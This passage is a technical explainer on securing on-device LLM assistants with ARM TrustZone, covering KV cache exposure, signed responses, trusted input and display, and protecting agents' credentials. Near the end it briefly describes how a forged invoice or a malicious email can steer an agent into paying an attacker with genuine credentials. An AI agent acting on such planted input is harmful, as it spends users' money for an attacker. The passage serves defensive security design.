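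How much the user benefits depends on what the assistant app saves. Most chat apps save a transcript so that the user can scroll back, and if the transcript is in an ordinary file, the attacker can read that instead of the KV cache. The benefit is greater for text that the app never saves, such as an extract from another app that it used for one answer and then discarded.

TZ-LLM wipes the KV cache after every answer, so there is no old cache to steal. But the app has to send the earlier conversation again with each follow-up question, which exposes the whole history at once to a newly compromised kernel. FlexServe saves its caches, so an app could in principle send only the new text.

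FlexServe protects both the prompt and the answer when the request comes from another trusted application (TA). For example, a payment TA could use the model to check whether a transaction looks fraudulent and act on the answer without showing it to the user. If the TA has to display the answer, however, the text normally reaches the screen through Android, where the kernel can read it.

### A signed answer, and who can check it

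The signed proof that FlexServe attaches to each response is useful when another device, such as a laptop or a company's server, sends the request and wants to know that the phone's kernel hasn't interfered. It works like this:

1. The remote device sends a request that contains the prompt and a number identifying the model.
2. The inference program in the secure world runs that model.
3. The program computes a hash of the request and a hash of the response, then signs them with its private key.
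4. The remote device computes the same two hashes from the request it sent and the response it received. It compares them with the signed ones and checks the signature.

If the kernel changes the prompt on the way in or the answer on the way out, the corresponding request or response hashes won't match. The kernel can't sign new hashes because it doesn't have the private key.

The remote device also needs evidence that the key belongs to genuine software on a genuine phone. In *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020), for example, trusted software hashes the protected program when it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the device manufacturer's certificate.

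The proof doesn't keep the text secret or reveal when a modified NPU driver has corrupted the results. An attacker could also replay an old answer to an identical request, unless the remote device puts a new random number, called a *nonce*, in each request. The request identifies the model by number, so the remote device has to trust the secure world to load the right weights.

A remote device can detect a changed prompt only if it has the original to compare it with. If the user typed the prompt on the phone, the kernel could have changed it before the assistant sent it, and the proof would then be a valid signature on the answer to the changed prompt.

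An app on the same phone can't rely on the proof, because the code that checks it runs in memory that the kernel controls. Wu and colleagues note that the kernel can change the app to skip the check. It could also let the check succeed and then replace the answer on the screen.

### Taking input before the kernel sees it

To keep a whole conversation private, trusted software has to control the devices used to enter text and display the answer. *Securing Smartphones* proposed a version of this in 2014, long before phones ran LLMs. In its design, a small trusted environment handles touchscreen signals before the operating system receives them. It also controls a *secure attention key*, a button that always reaches the trusted software, so an ordinary app can't intercept it.

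Offline Model Guard protects both the company's speech model and the user's recordings, including voice features that could identify the speaker. TrustZone assigns the microphone to the secure world, and the model runs in a small isolated environment called an *enclave*, which has its own processor core and a block of memory protected by the TZASC. When the enclave requests audio, the secure world checks its permission, reads the microphone and puts the recording directly into memory that the two share, so Android never handles the sound.

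Bayerl and colleagues tested this on a development board with a 49 KB model that recognized ten spoken words. The model took 387 milliseconds to process 100 one-second recordings, compared with 379 without protection, and was right 75% of the time in both cases. These times exclude fetching audio from the microphone, which requires switching from the enclave to the secure world and back. Each switch takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so if the enclave fetched audio every 20 milliseconds, switching would use about 3% of one core's time.

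An LLM would be much harder to fit into this system because it needs over 100,000 times as much memory as the keyword model, all in one contiguous block. But the secure microphone could feed a separate speech recognizer. Bayerl and colleagues mention one from Google that takes up only 80 MB, about 1% of the size of an 8 GB LLM. The recognizer would have to pass its text to the LLM inside the secure world, because a compromised kernel could read any text passed to an ordinary app.

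Speech might be an easier way to enter a private prompt than typing, since it doesn't need a trusted keyboard. The answer would still need a trusted screen or speaker. Android can't use the microphone for calls while the secure world controls it, so control would have to switch between them.

Driver software is the greater difficulty. *LEAP* (2021) considers moving all the drivers that apps need into the secure world but rejects the idea, for much the same reasons that make an NPU driver hard to move. *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (2021) instead keeps secure-world drivers simple by giving up speed and frequent device sharing. It argues that trusted applications usually need only basic device features and can take turns using a device. This approach suits a typed prompt of a few hundred bytes much better than loading 8 GB of weights.

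A protected virtual machine might avoid some of the porting. ASGARD already gives its guest direct use of the NPU, and a hypervisor could in principle also give the guest direct use of the touchscreen, with the ordinary Linux driver. Moon and colleagues did not test this.

The user also has to know which side is in control, because a compromised kernel could draw a convincing fake of the trusted keyboard. Phone makers could address this with an indicator that the kernel can't change. Apple has built one, a dot on the display, for the camera of the MacBook Neo, a laptop with an iPhone chip. Apple says that even software with kernel privileges can't use the camera without lighting the dot. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026) disputes the assumption that a separate light would be significantly more secure. The dot warns the user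 that the camera is on but doesn't hide the picture from a compromised kernel.

No phone appears to offer a protected microphone or keyboard for a general assistant. Bayerl and colleagues had to use a development board because most vendors restrict developers' access to TrustZone.

### A trusted screen that phones have shipped

Some Android phones have a trusted screen, but only for short confirmations. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a dialog, available on supported devices since Android 9, that shows a message and asks the user to approve it. The result is reliable even if an attacker has compromised the kernel. According to the Android Developers Blog (2018), the feature was optional from the start, and the Pixel 3 and 3 XL were the first phones to support it.

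The dialog protects the message from alteration but doesn't keep it secret. An ordinary app supplies the text, so the kernel can read it first, and Android warns developers not to assume it stays confidential.

The trusted screen would also be poorly suited to chat. Android's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires the dialog to ignore input for at least a second so that users don't accidentally approve an unexpected message. The dialog works only in portrait orientation, because an attacker might use rotation to put a button in a misleading place. Notifications can't appear over it, and an incoming call can cancel it.

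Even this simple dialog was hard to maintain. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* records a change to Android's code that marked the feature as deprecated. The stated reasons were that phone makers needed a lot of device-specific code in the TEE, that they couldn't share one implementation, and that few app developers used the feature. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records that Android's developers later undid the change as an inadvertent partial deprecation. An assistant would be much harder to maintain because it needs a keyboard in many languages and a way to scroll through long answers.

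### What an agent needs

An *agent* is an assistant that acts for the user, for example by reading the screen and calling other apps. Abdollahi and colleagues list the parts that need protection, including the agent's code, its *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the KV cache, and the credentials that apps use to access outside services. Public weights also need protection from tampering, because changing even one critical weight can badly damage a model's output.

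AgenTEE puts outside apps in their own realms, alongside the realms for the agent and the model. A travel app's login token, for instance, never has to enter normal memory. This matters because an attacker who copies a token may be able to use it from another computer long after the user has fixed the phone.

AgenTEE leaves the user interface in Android. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust the part of the phone that carries their requests, and treat the case where users can't as out of scope. AgenTEE therefore protects companies' secrets from a compromised kernel better than it protects users' requests.

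Isolation does even less for screen contents, because ordinary apps produce them and the kernel can already read them. Isolation could still protect what the agent accumulates, such as notes on the user's habits drawn from many apps. An attacker who compromised the kernel later would then be able to read the current screen but not the months of notes collected before the attack.

A compromised kernel can also deceive an agent that it can't read. It could show the agent a forged invoice with the attacker's account number, and the agent might pay it using genuine credentials. The weights and KV cache would be intact, and a signed proof would correctly show that the model produced its answer from that input. A malicious email can cause the same harm without compromising the kernel, because LLMs can't reliably tell the user's instructions from other text in their input.

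Huang and colleagues recommend tracking where an agent's information comes from, limiting its permissions to the current task, and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. On a compromised phone, these measures help only if software outside the kernel's control enforces them. For example, the secure world could hold the agent's payment credentials and use them only for payments up to a set amount.

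For larger payments, the existing trusted screen would be useful even though what it shows isn't secret. The bank would send a nonce, the dialog would show the amount and the payee, and the phone would sign the text and the nonce if the user approved. According to the official instructions, as reproduced by AICP, a project that publishes its own version of Android, the receiving service should then check the nonce and check that the signed text exactly matches what it expected, since the text is the only part the user has approved. The user would still have to notice if the payee was wrong.

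Signing the agent's actions works only when an outside service can refuse unsigned ones. If the agent sends a text message through an ordinary app, nobody checks for a signature, so a compromised kernel could send the message without the agent.
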